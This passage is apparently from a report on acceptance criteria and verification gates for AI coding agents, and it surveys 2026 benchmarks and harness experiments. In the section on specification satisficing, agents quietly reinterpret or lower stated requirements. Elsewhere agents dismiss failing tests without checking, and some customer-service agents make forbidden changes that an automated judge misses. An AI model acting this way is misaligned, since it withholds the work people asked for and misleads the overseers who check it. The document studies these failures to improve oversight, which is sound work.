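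Grabowski illustrates the engine with this example but reports no measurements of whether it reduces drift. The design also works less well for programs whose parts connect only at runtime, because a developer has to declare those connections by hand.

The shop could catch changes in behaviour by keeping the acceptance tests from its gates and rerunning them after every later change. The check of July 2019 against the old tax return should stay valid for as long as the return does. Other tests will eventually fail because the owner has changed a requirement. The owner then has to decide whether to correct the code or update the test and the specification together.

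## How well criteria written in advance anticipate real failures

The shop's row count could not have caught the orders that ended up in the wrong month, because it didn't check dates and nobody had written a criterion that did. Gates therefore depend on how well someone guessed, before the work began, what would go wrong. Several experiments from 2026 give an idea of how accurate such guesses are.

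### Three ways past a gate

A fault can pass a gate because no criterion covers it, as with the months, or because a criterion is wrong or too loose, like a row count that can match by accident. A sound criterion can also be checked badly, as when a language model looks up a dozen orders, finds them all and reports that none are missing. A better checker helps only with the last problem. The shop needs someone who knows the business to find missing criteria, and someone to find loose ones by trying to satisfy them with bad work.

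Let c be the share of all failures that a sound criterion covers, and d the share of those covered failures that the checks catch. The share that escapes is:

E = 1 − cd

If sound criteria cover 70% of failures (c = 0.7) and the checker catches 80% of those (d = 0.8), the gates catch 56% of all failures. The other 44% escape, 30% because no sound criterion covers them and 14% because the checker misses them. A perfect checker would still let 30% through. Raising c to 0.9 with the same checker would do slightly better, letting 28% through.

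Developers can estimate d by planting faults that break a criterion and counting how many the checker finds. They rarely measure c, because that requires a list of failures that includes the ones nobody anticipated. The shop could make a rough estimate of c afterwards. Suppose its gates stop 28 faults, and the owner and customers find another 22 over the following year. The owner reviews the 22 and decides that sound criteria covered seven of them. Criteria then covered 35 (28 + 7) of the 50 known faults (c = 0.7), and the checks caught 28 of those 35 (d = 0.8).

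The true share of escaped failures would be higher, because the count leaves out undiscovered faults. It also leaves out mistakes the agent avoided because it had read the criteria, so the formula doesn't measure the criteria's full benefit.

### Explicit criteria in FeatureArc

Researchers can get around part of this problem with hidden tests, which identify failures regardless of what the agent checked. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark from Tencent, combines such tests with unusually explicit criteria. It has 73 tasks with 263 stages, drawn from the histories of 53 open-source projects. Each task follows a single feature from its first version through one or more extensions. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then one that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for files as input.

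For each stage, the agent receives a requirements document with acceptance criteria, and the exact names, inputs and error messages that the new code must use. It keeps the same session and files across stages. Hidden tests check each stage, but the agent never learns the results and builds the next stage on whatever it has produced. At the end, another set of hidden tests checks the whole feature.

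The ten agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs but completed the whole feature in only 28.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%. Agents completed 44.4% of the features with two stages, but only 1.5% of those with five or more. Of the 273 runs that passed the tests for the last stage, 69 failed the tests for the whole feature, so a final check of only the newest part would have missed those failures.

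Wang and colleagues also had three language models read the logs and record which criteria each agent's own tests had exercised. Stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time when the agent's tests exercised every criterion, and 42.1% of the time when they exercised only some. The difference was about the same when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task (50.4% against 38.5%). Testing every criterion seems to help, but nearly half of the stages tested this way still failed the hidden tests.

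Most of these faulty stages, 62%, followed an earlier failed stage that the agent hadn't noticed. But in 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though nothing had gone wrong in the stage before and the agent's own tests exercised every criterion and passed. In 54.4% of these, the agent got the logic wrong or misread the specification. In another 24.3%, it missed a case or built only part of what the specification required. An agent can test the right behaviour but check for the wrong result, as the shop's agent did when it based its test on its misreading of the dates.

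One of the researchers randomly sampled 60 such stages and identified the source of the first expectation each had failed. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations explicitly and implied another 12, so the written text covered 46 of the 60, or 77%. The other 14 followed only from the initial code.

The 0.77 figure is not a reliable estimate of c for ordinary work. The model that wrote the specifications had seen the hidden tests, whereas a shop owner writing criteria in advance has no such tests to consult. The researchers also removed five candidate tasks because their tests required unspecified behaviour.

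In *FeatureArc*, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests, compared with 45.2% of those that ended with a failing test, so the agent's last test result barely predicted whether the work was correct. Agents dismissed 321 of the 367 failing results as unrelated or as older than their own changes, but checked this against the starting code in only 23 cases.

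After failing a stage, agents never noticed the error in 94.9% of cases. They passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 22.6% of stages that followed a failed stage, compared with 70.2% of stages that followed a passed one. Agents repaired the error in 34 of the 50 cases where they noticed it, so they seem much better at repairing such errors than at finding them.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from Python projects. The ten agents tested completed between 66% and 84% of individual requests, depending on the model, but on average only 51% of the chains. Agents treated a request as done once their own tests passed. When asked to judge whether a finished implementation was correct, models were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

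### What specifications leave out

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring c because it traced failures back to the specification. In its July 2026 experiment, agents had to rebuild 200 existing command-line programs from the documentation and a copy they could run but not read. One agent tried out the program and wrote a specification, and a second agent wrote the code. Adding the specification step raised GPT-5.5's average score on the hidden tests from 59.0% to 65.1%.

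The researchers then sampled 50 failures from four models and compared the test, the specification and the code by hand:

| What went wrong | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| The specification left the behaviour out | 10% | It never mentions an option |
| The specification described it wrongly | 4% | It names the wrong output channel for a message |
| The specification described it inaccurately | 26% | It mentions an error but not the error code |
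| The specification was right but the agent built it wrongly | 52% | The program accepts an option and then ignores it |
| The test environment caused the failure | 8% | A missing tool makes the program time out |

Excluding the four environment failures, an adequate description covered 26 of 46 failures, or 57%. If criteria written in advance covered the same share and the checks caught 80% of the covered failures, about 54% of all failures would escape. Because the sample is small, the true share covered could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 70%.

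Inaccurate descriptions were more than twice as common as omissions. This sample suggests that reviewers should spend at least as much time checking existing criteria as looking for missing topics. For example, "An invalid date must produce an error" looks complete, but two programs could handle the error differently.

Unlike most written criteria, Chen and colleagues' specifications came from existing programs. The first agent had a lot to discover, and its trials ran only 55% to 58% of the programs' lines, depending on the model, but it could have answered any question by running the program. The shop's import is somewhat similar, because anyone can open the old spreadsheets and check the date formats, but the search page has no earlier version to consult.

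Even carefully written requirements leave out what seems obvious to the people who write them. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, using Given/When/Then scenarios from eight open-source projects. Agents had to write a test for each scenario without seeing the code that implemented it. The researchers then introduced small faults into the program and compared which ones the agent's test and the developers' own test caught.

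In the setup that produced the most usable tests, 82.8% of the agent's tests ran and accepted the correct program, but only 33.8% also caught every fault that the developers' test caught. That standard excludes a test that misses even one fault in a hundred. When the researchers required tests to catch only 95% of those faults, the figure rose to 53.9%.

Of 200 sampled tests that fell short, 90% to 99%, depending on the setup, did so where the scenario had left something unstated, usually how to create the starting state or what else should be true at the end. In one project, the scenarios named a few fields of a server's response, while the developers' tests compared the whole response. Agents wrote 320 passing tests for 25 such scenarios, and nine of them caught every fault. When a researcher stated in 17 of these scenarios that the whole response had to match, the number of one agent's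 tests that caught every fault rose from 2 to 14.

Using a more expensive model made much less difference. GPT-6 Sol cost 30 times as much per test as GPT-6 Luna, but its share of fully effective tests was only 3 percentage points higher. In 120 of the 200 sampled cases, however, the missing information was in project files the agent could read, so telling it to look there could help. A weaker test may also reflect a fair reading of a narrow requirement, since the developers' test is based on just one interpretation.

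The shop's scenario for the search page has the same kind of gap. It requires a search to list a customer's orders from 2019 and 2024, so a page that listed them all with the wrong amounts would pass. The owner would find that unacceptable, but wouldn't have thought to specify that the amounts should be right.

### Asking the client

An agent can ask about what the request leaves out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested this on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and can put as many questions as it likes to a simulated client. The client knows all the requirements but answers only what the agent asks. The table shows how many tasks passed every acceptance test:

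| Model | No questions | Questions during coding | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped the agents greatly, but they stopped too soon. On average, they obtained complete information about 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They could infer some of the others from the files supplied with the task. Even so, GPT-6 Astra, the most successful of the nine models in the main comparison, completed only 67% of the tasks.

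Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could ask questions throughout the work. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have confused earlier assumptions with the client's later answers, but they didn't test this. For the shop, the result favours a long interview before the import, but it doesn't mean the agent should keep quiet when it finds something strange in the 2019 file.

In a real interview, the shop's owner might mention the old tax returns without being asked, which the simulated client would not do. But the simulated client had a complete list of requirements, and few owners do. In the records of the original jobs, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, some of them perhaps only once the client had some work to look at.

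### Requirements that agents argue away

Sometimes the specification states a requirement clearly, the agent thinks of a way to meet it, and the agent then does something else. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this *specification satisficing*. By their definition, the agent considers a choice that meets the requirement but commits to another that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. They distinguish four types of reason, which might look like this in the shop:

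- *Reinterpretation:* "every order" means every completed order, so the cancelled ones can stay out of the database.
- *Narrowed scope:* nobody will place an order during the switch, so the program needn't handle that case.
- *Lowered standard:* the monthly totals are within a few euros of the tax returns, which is close enough.
- *Perceived conflict:* the search page can't find every order unless the agent removes some spaces from the old files, so the rule about those files has to give way.

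In one of Wang and Zhang's cases, a function had to repair failed fields in a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields the program had already read correctly. The agent first planned to change only the failed fields. It then decided to merge in all the new data, which could overwrite good fields, and described this in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The result failed two of 69 tests.

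Such a failure counts towards c because a criterion covers it. However, the agent may build the same excuse into its tests. For example, an agent that has decided to leave out cancelled orders will probably leave them out of its test too.

Asking the agent to look for its mistakes doesn't help much, because it doesn't count a decision to handle a requirement differently as a mistake. Wang and Zhang's remedy, SatisFix, interrupts the agent just before it writes code. It sends a message, presented as coming from the people who wrote the task, saying that they may revise the description and asking the agent to list every requirement it has decided to handle differently, and why. SatisFix then tells the agent that the description will stay as it is, and has it compare each listed choice with the original text.

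On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, SatisFix raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. In a separate comparison of single runs, the unaided agent solved 43.4% of the tasks, an agent that reread the task and reviewed its plan for mistakes solved 44.2%, and the agent with SatisFix solved 49.6%. Results vary by about three points from run to run, so the exact differences are uncertain, but rereading and plan review alone don't seem to explain the gain.

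The shop could ask the same question at its gates, and there it would be asking sincerely, because the owner might change the specification. The checker would learn where to look from an answer such as "I treated cancelled orders as out of scope." The checker should see the agent's choice but not its reason, which may be persuasive.

### Needs that appear only in use

An agent can also follow an explicit specification exactly without producing what anybody wanted. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a system for grading university exams that Weber built with an AI assistant, which wrote all the code. She set the acceptance criteria for each feature before writing any prompt. One feature was a report for students who came to discuss their grades, and its criteria called for a checkbox for each item in the grading scheme. The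 assistant built the checkboxes and the tests passed, but the students needed feedback they could read, which took two revisions to produce.

A better interview would probably not have prevented this, because Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so there was no miscommunication between people. She learned what the report needed by looking at one that met her criteria.

In other failures in the same project, the criteria were sound but the tests were unrealistic. Four features passed the full test suite and then failed in use because the tests used simple stand-ins for the browser and the language model. The real browser did not display a document preview, and the real model hit a length limit and returned an empty result. In a more serious failure, changes to one exam appeared in another because of a hidden assumption about how the program identified questions. Several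 hundred tests passed despite this fault, which a person later noticed on the screen.

Weber and colleagues distinguish requirements people can know in advance, such as data protection rules, from those they can discover only by building something and reacting to it. They are reporting on their own experience, so they can't establish how common each kind is. But the distinction is another reason to wait until there is something to look at before writing the detailed criteria for the shop's search page.

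Games are an extreme case because players care about more than whether the rules work. In *3D GameDev Arena*, a separate agent writes the criteria before any game exists, then another model splits each criterion into smaller items and freezes them. Every game for a task has to meet the same items, although the test code differs because each game is structured differently inside. Players also tried pairs of games made for the same task and voted without knowing which agent had built them.

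| Agent | Functional score | 3D presentation | Playability | Player preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

The preference score is the percentage of comparisons an agent's games would be expected to win against an average opponent. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra were practically equal on the functional criteria, but players liked Astra's games far more. A gate based on the functional score would have treated the two agents alike.

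The middle columns come from a model that judged recordings of each game. Its criteria caught some of what the functional tests missed, since Kimi's games scored much lower on presentation. But they still didn't capture everything the players cared about. The model ranked Kimi above GLM-5.3, and the players disagreed. The researchers suggest that short, silent recordings can't show what it is like to play a whole session.

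Some of the gap may come from the functional score counting every criterion equally. The two agents each lost about 40 points, but they may have failed different criteria. Mandatory criteria would help with this, but not with qualities that no criterion covers.

Kimi spent 63.5% of its debugging on type checks and isolated tests, which never display the game, while the two GPT agents spent about 90% of theirs on complete builds and browser tests. The agents used different harnesses and models, so this doesn't prove that live testing made the games better. Losing sight of the task is an unlikely explanation, because nearly all sampled operations served the goal.

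### Revising criteria without lowering them

If some needs appear only in use, the criteria have to be open to change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for writing checks on language model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, an effect the paper calls *criteria drift*. They added some criteria when they saw new kinds of faults and reinterpreted others. Shankar and colleagues concluded that people can't settle some criteria before seeing any output. The study was small and didn't involve long agent runs, but Weber's report for students is consistent with its findings.

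Revising criteria is risky because, when work has just failed a criterion, changing the criterion is the easiest way to make the work pass. *3D GameDev Arena* avoids this problem by freezing its criteria, which makes sense for a benchmark that must judge every agent by the same standard. The shop wants a system that works, so it needs a way to revise its criteria as it learns from failures, without letting the agent negotiate for easier ones.

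Suppose that an owner who started with only the row count has now found July orders in April. The shop could add a criterion in these steps:

1. The harness records the failure and reopens the import. The import stays failed until it has been repaired, whatever happens to the criteria.
2. The owner works out how the fault escaped. If a sound criterion already covered it, the check needs repair and the criterion can stay as it is.
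3. If not, the owner writes a criterion for the kind of fault, not the single case. "July 2019 must total €9,120" would let the agent repair one month. "Every month must equal its tax return" covers the others too.
4. The checker runs the new criterion on the faulty import, where it must fail, and on the repaired one, where it must pass.
5. The checker then runs all the old criteria again, along with the new one, on the import and everything built from it.

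The fourth step is easy to skip, but without it nobody knows whether the new check would have caught the fault. Li and colleagues checked the acceptance tests in *SWE-Clar* in a similar way. For each task, they confirmed that the tests accepted two different correct programs and rejected one written to break a requirement.

Adding a criterion can cause extra work, but it can't make bad work pass as long as the old criteria stay in force. Removing or loosening a criterion can make bad work pass, so the two kinds of change should have different rules. The harness could let the checker add criteria without approval and require the owner's decision for any change that would allow more work to pass. The executor could propose both kinds of change but not make them.

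Weber's project has a limit that can only get stricter. One of its tests counts the places where the code for the screens depends directly on lower-level code that it should not use. The test fails if a change adds another. When somebody removes one, the limit drops to the new count. The shop could treat incomplete records the same way. If 40 imported orders have no customer name, the limit starts at 40. Once the agent has found ten of the names, any later version with more than 30 nameless orders fails.

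Sometimes a criterion is wrong. Suppose the import fails for March 2018 because the tax return contains an addition error. The owner can show the error on paper without referring to the agent's work, which is a good sign that changing the criterion is legitimate. "The total is nearly right" is a much worse reason, because nobody would have offered it before the import failed. Even with a good reason, the exception should cover only March 2018, and the harness should record it like any other approved change. The checker can then rerun the revised criterion on work known to be bad, such as an import that puts a July order in April, to make sure that work still fails.

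The list of criteria will grow, and a long list takes longer to check and produces more false alarms. The owner can safely merge two criteria if the merged version still rejects every piece of faulty work that either of them rejected. The owner can test this only if somebody has kept the faulty work.

A criterion added after a failure is best at catching the same failure again, which is of limited use to a shop that moves its records only once. The owner would gain more by having the agent import one old year and one recent year of records first, then checking the results and correcting the criteria before the agent imports the rest.

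Weber and colleagues also began to record the assumptions behind their decisions, each with a condition for revisiting it. They had not recorded the assumption that mixed up the exams. When a later change called a recorded assumption into question, they noticed because they had written it down. The shop's specification could record the assumption that every spreadsheet covers one calendar year, and require somebody to check it whenever the agent opens another file.

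## Runs with milestone gates compared with runs without them

A gate that misses some faults is still worth having if runs without it turn out worse. Testing this requires giving the same job to an agent with gates and to one without. Few researchers have done this for long tasks, and most existing comparisons changed several things at once.

### What a fair comparison needs

Runs with and without gates need the same model and task. They also need comparable budgets, because an agent without gates could use the resources that checking would take to do more of the work itself. Peng and colleagues recommend comparing runs with equal budgets for each stage and, separately, runs with equal budgets overall. If researchers can't match the budgets, they should treat the extra resources as part of what they are testing.

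An agent without gates often stops long before it has spent as much as a gated one, so the experimenter has to keep it working for a fair comparison. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) did this when comparing a single agent with several working in parallel, prompting the single agent to continue whenever it stopped, until its time ran out. The parallel agents were ahead at equal running time. At equal cost, they finished clearly ahead on one project but behind on another.

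The person who judges the finished systems should not be the one who wrote the acceptance criteria for the gates. If the shop's gates check only the row count, and the judge also grades both systems by row count, the gated run will look better even if it recorded July orders under April.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that an independent judge can also be unreliable. In 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations, agents could change bookings and orders. A language model that judged the transcripts agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2% of cases. In a sample of 120 conversations, two people identified 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The model passed all 11, but a simple rule caught all of them by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred.

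One run with gates and one without aren't enough for a comparison, because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks. The largest difference in success rate was 8 percentage points, and the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 0 to 18. An experimenter would need roughly 390 independent runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60%.

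### A game maker built with and without gates

The best-known comparison falls well short of this. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, ran it for the March 2026 post *Harness design for long-running application development*. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence prompt for a retro video game maker with level and character editors and a play mode.

In one run, a single agent worked from that sentence. The other run used Anthropic's full harness, in which a planner wrote the specification and each of the ten sprints had its own contract and gate. At each gate, the checker clicked through the running program and tested its server and database. If the sprint failed, the executor received a list of faults.

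| | Single agent | Ten gated sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Working from | One sentence | A plan with 16 features |
| Playing a game | Characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls | Playable, with faults |

The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the code connecting the characters to the game was faulty, and nothing on the screen showed this. In the gated version, Rajasekaran could move his character and play, although the character overlapped with a platform after a jump and one level had a wall too high to get past.

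The checker's records are the most direct evidence that the gates were useful. In one sprint, a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. In another case, the Delete key didn't remove a character the user had selected. The checker marked both criteria as failed and identified the cause of each fault in the code. The records can't show whether the executor would have found these faults later by itself.

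The comparison used one run of each kind, and Rajasekaran judged both. He had also written the grading criteria and tuned the checker until its verdicts resembled his own. He is almost certainly right that one game responded to the controls and the other didn't, but his impressions of polish and usability are less reliable.

The difference in budget is harder to dismiss. For $200, he could have run the single agent 22 times. If each attempt had only a 10% chance of producing a playable game, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. Somebody would still have had to try all 22 games to find a playable one.

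### Removing the sprints

Rajasekaran then tried to make the harness cheaper. He first cut so much that he couldn't reproduce the earlier quality or tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing one component at a time. When Anthropic released the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, he removed the sprints, and the checker now examined the product only after a complete build. He kept the planner because without it the executor started building without a specification and produced a program with fewer features.

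The new task was a music production program that runs in a browser. The checker sent the work back twice:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First check | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second check | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third check | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

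The executor worked coherently for more than two hours without a gate but left out core features that the specification explicitly required. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. After the second build, users still couldn't split a clip or record sound. In the finished program, Rajasekaran made a short piece of music by instructing the built-in agent.

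The three checks together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, while the two rebuilding phases they led to cost $42.77, or 34%. The rebuilding was worth the money because the features really were missing, but a checker that raised false alarms could have led to similar spending with no benefit.

This run doesn't show that the sprints had become useless, because the model and the task had both changed and Rajasekaran had also improved the prompts for building AI features. The post doesn't report a run of the music program by Opus 4.6 with sprints or by a single agent, so the drop from $200 to $124.70 could have several causes. The missing features were also fairly easy to add at the end, whereas misread dates in the shop's import would do more damage by then.

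### When a check is worth its cost

Rajasekaran concludes that a checker is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. His builds were near the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do reliably alone, and the checker found significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more without help, so the checker became unnecessary for many tasks, but it still helped with the parts that remained difficult.

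A simple calculation shows why the boundary moves. Let p be the chance that the work is faulty, c the chance that the check catches the fault, L the extra cost if the fault surfaces later, and k the cost of the check. Ignoring false alarms, the check pays for itself on average if

p × c × L > k

Suppose a check costs $3 and catches 80% of faults, and a late repair costs an extra $100. If the model gets the work wrong 10% of the time, the check saves an average of $8 in repairs. If a better model gets it wrong only 2% of the time, the check saves $1.60, which is less than it costs. But if a fault in the shop's final switch would cost $10,000 in lost orders, the same check saves an average of $160 even with the better model. Rajasekaran's rule is based only on the model's reliability, so an owner should also consider the cost of a mistake.

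A small pilot described in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* found a similar pattern for specifications. On a banking program with 20 rules, working from a specification raised a weaker model's score by about 21 points and a strong model, which had little room to improve, gained about two.

It is hard to know in advance which side of the boundary a task is on. Rajasekaran advises re-examining the harness whenever a new model arrives and removing the parts that no longer help. A team that builds similar programs every week can do this, but a shop that moves its records only once can't, so it has more reason to keep a check that takes little effort, even if it may not need it.

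### Experiments with independent grading

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), comes much closer to a fair comparison. The researchers tested 17 ways of checking an agent's work with seven models, on selected tasks from two existing benchmarks of command-line work and software repair. Each model tried each task three times, and automatic graders marked each attempt as a success or failure.

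In some designs, the harness interrupted the agent when it tried to finish and prompted it to check its own work, or rejected the work outright. In others, a separate, fairly cheap model reviewed the work in a fresh context. This reviewer could run its own tests but couldn't change anything. The agent then made the repairs.

| | Gain on command-line tasks | Gain on software repairs | Cost compared with no added check |
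|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rechecks its own work | 0.7 to 6.0 points | −0.5 to 6.2 points | Up to 1.76 times |
| A separate model reviews it | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The designs that rejected the agent's work made it do more without telling it what was wrong, so they partly control for extra computation. They cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the unchecked runs. Separate review did better on the command-line tasks for less money, so extra effort by the agent can't explain its advantage. On software repairs, the best designs of each kind improved results by about the same amount, but review was again cheaper.

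In one task, an agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in a log. It tested its pattern and said it was finished, but a reviewer tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. The agent fixed the pattern and passed. In another task, an agent told to recheck its work published some test content and left it there. It failed the task, which the same model had passed without the recheck.

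All these checks came at the end of a task, so Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether gates between milestones would do better. The tasks were also much shorter than a six-hour build.

Im ran the customer-service tasks with and without gates and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. Without gates, agents made them in 11.1% of conversations. Of the three versions of the gate, one recorded a failed check but let the change through, another did the same after giving the agent up to two more tries, and only the third could block the change. The traces suggest the gates did poorly partly because the evidence summary given to the checking model left out facts such as an order's status, so the gate rejected valid requests. The agents and the checker were GPT-4.1 models, which are now old, but a newer checker couldn't judge missing facts either.

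Gates written as ordinary program rules did better in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), where four of them raised an agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% and the rate at which it succeeded five times out of five from 8.0% to 26.0%. The researchers then removed gates one at a time from a set of five. Success fell only when they removed the gate that checked whether a cancellation was allowed, so one gate may account for the whole improvement in a harness with five. Some of the others blocked real violations without raising the success rate, and one was often wrong.

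### Spec Kit Agents and 88,052 pull requests

*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tested checks between the stages of spec-driven development. The system follows Spec Kit's four steps and adds two kinds of *hooks*, which are programs that run automatically at fixed points. A discovery hook searches the existing code before each step. A validation hook checks the result afterwards, for example by confirming that the files named in a plan exist. After the code is written, the validation hook runs the project's tests.

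The experiment covered 32 features in five software projects. Each feature went through four setups, for 128 runs in all, with the model MiniMax-M2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers also tried each hook alone:

| Setup | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Code written directly | 3.46 | 14.4 min |
| Spec Kit's four steps | 3.51 | 24.0 min |
| Four steps with discovery hooks | 3.53 | 25.5 min |
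| Four steps with validation hooks | 3.57 | 31.2 min |
| Four steps with both | 3.66 | 37.2 min |

Using both hooks together added 0.15 points, a statistically significant gain, but also added 13.2 minutes. The validation hooks, which are the closest thing to gates, added 0.06 points on their own, which could easily be chance. The projects' existing tests couldn't distinguish between the setups because nearly all the work passed them.

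In a blind comparison, people did not share the model's preference. In 60 votes on six features, they chose the version without hooks 19 times, chose the version with hooks eight times, and called a tie 33 times. Six features are too few to conclude that the hooks made the code worse, but the votes do not support the claim that the hooks improved it.

This test was more controlled than Anthropic's because the model and features were fixed, but the hooks also gave the agent more information and more time. The runs were also short, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that spread over many hours.

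Hill's *Does spec-driven development reduce defects?* (2026) examined the effect in ordinary projects on a much larger scale, using 88,052 *pull requests* (proposed sets of changes to a program) from 119 repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it identified spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the description.

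None of these signs shows whether anyone checked the work against the requirements, or whether a failed check would have stopped it. A correlation between these signs and defects, positive or negative, would therefore be weak evidence about gates. Careful teams may write better descriptions and also test more. Teams may write the longest descriptions for the riskiest changes, which could make specifications look harmful.

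Peng and colleagues report that on one benchmark of very long software tasks, none of the 71 runs that used compaction succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Such a pattern can be misleading, because compaction may have caused the failures, or runs that were already in trouble may have gone on long enough to need it.

### Four explanations for one improvement

When a gated run does better, the gate is only one possible reason. Each of the others needs its own control:

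| What may have helped | How to test it in the shop |
|---|---|
| More computation | Tell the agent without gates to keep working until it has spent as much |
| A better specification | Give both agents the same detailed specification |
| A fresh context | Start a new session at the same milestones in both runs |
| The gate | Run the same checks in both, but act on the verdicts in only one |

Anthropic's game maker changed the first two along with the gates. Its executor worked in one continuous session, so a fresh context could have helped only the checker. LongHorizon-Harness's gains also came with a manager and usually higher token use, and it restarted its executor in every round.

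In a pilot that InfoQ published, models succeeded on simple programming tasks 59% of the time when they wrote code immediately, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they only reasoned about difficult cases first, with no specification. The improvement that seems to come from writing a specification may therefore come from the extra computation before coding.

On the harder banking program, a weak model scored 23.8% whether it was asked for code alone or for a specification and code in a single prompt. It scored 45% when it wrote the specification first and then built from it in a separate step. However, the two-step approach also used the model twice, and with only four runs the difference could be due to chance.

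In the same pilot, five experienced developers reviewed AI-written banking programs with and without an approved specification. With the specification, they found 52.5% of the known faults in 48 minutes, compared with 51.8% in 27 minutes without it. The specification also let them connect 81% of their findings to a particular requirement, which they couldn't do without a list of requirements to cite. If this holds more widely, criteria may help a checker less with noticing faults than with deciding whether something it has noticed is a fault. However, these reviewers weren't allowed to run the code, and a program that checks monthly totals would gain much more from having the correct figures.

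The easiest control to overlook is one where the harness runs the checks but lets the work continue whatever they find. Any difference between these runs and gated runs then comes from stopping and repairing. Im's first version worked this way, but only on short conversations. A similar test on long builds would cost about $97,000 for 390 runs with the stop rule and 390 without it, at $124.70 a run. A company that moves records for many shops could collect the same evidence more cheaply by randomly assigning the two versions to trial imports on copies of the files and having somebody else compare the results with the old tax returns.
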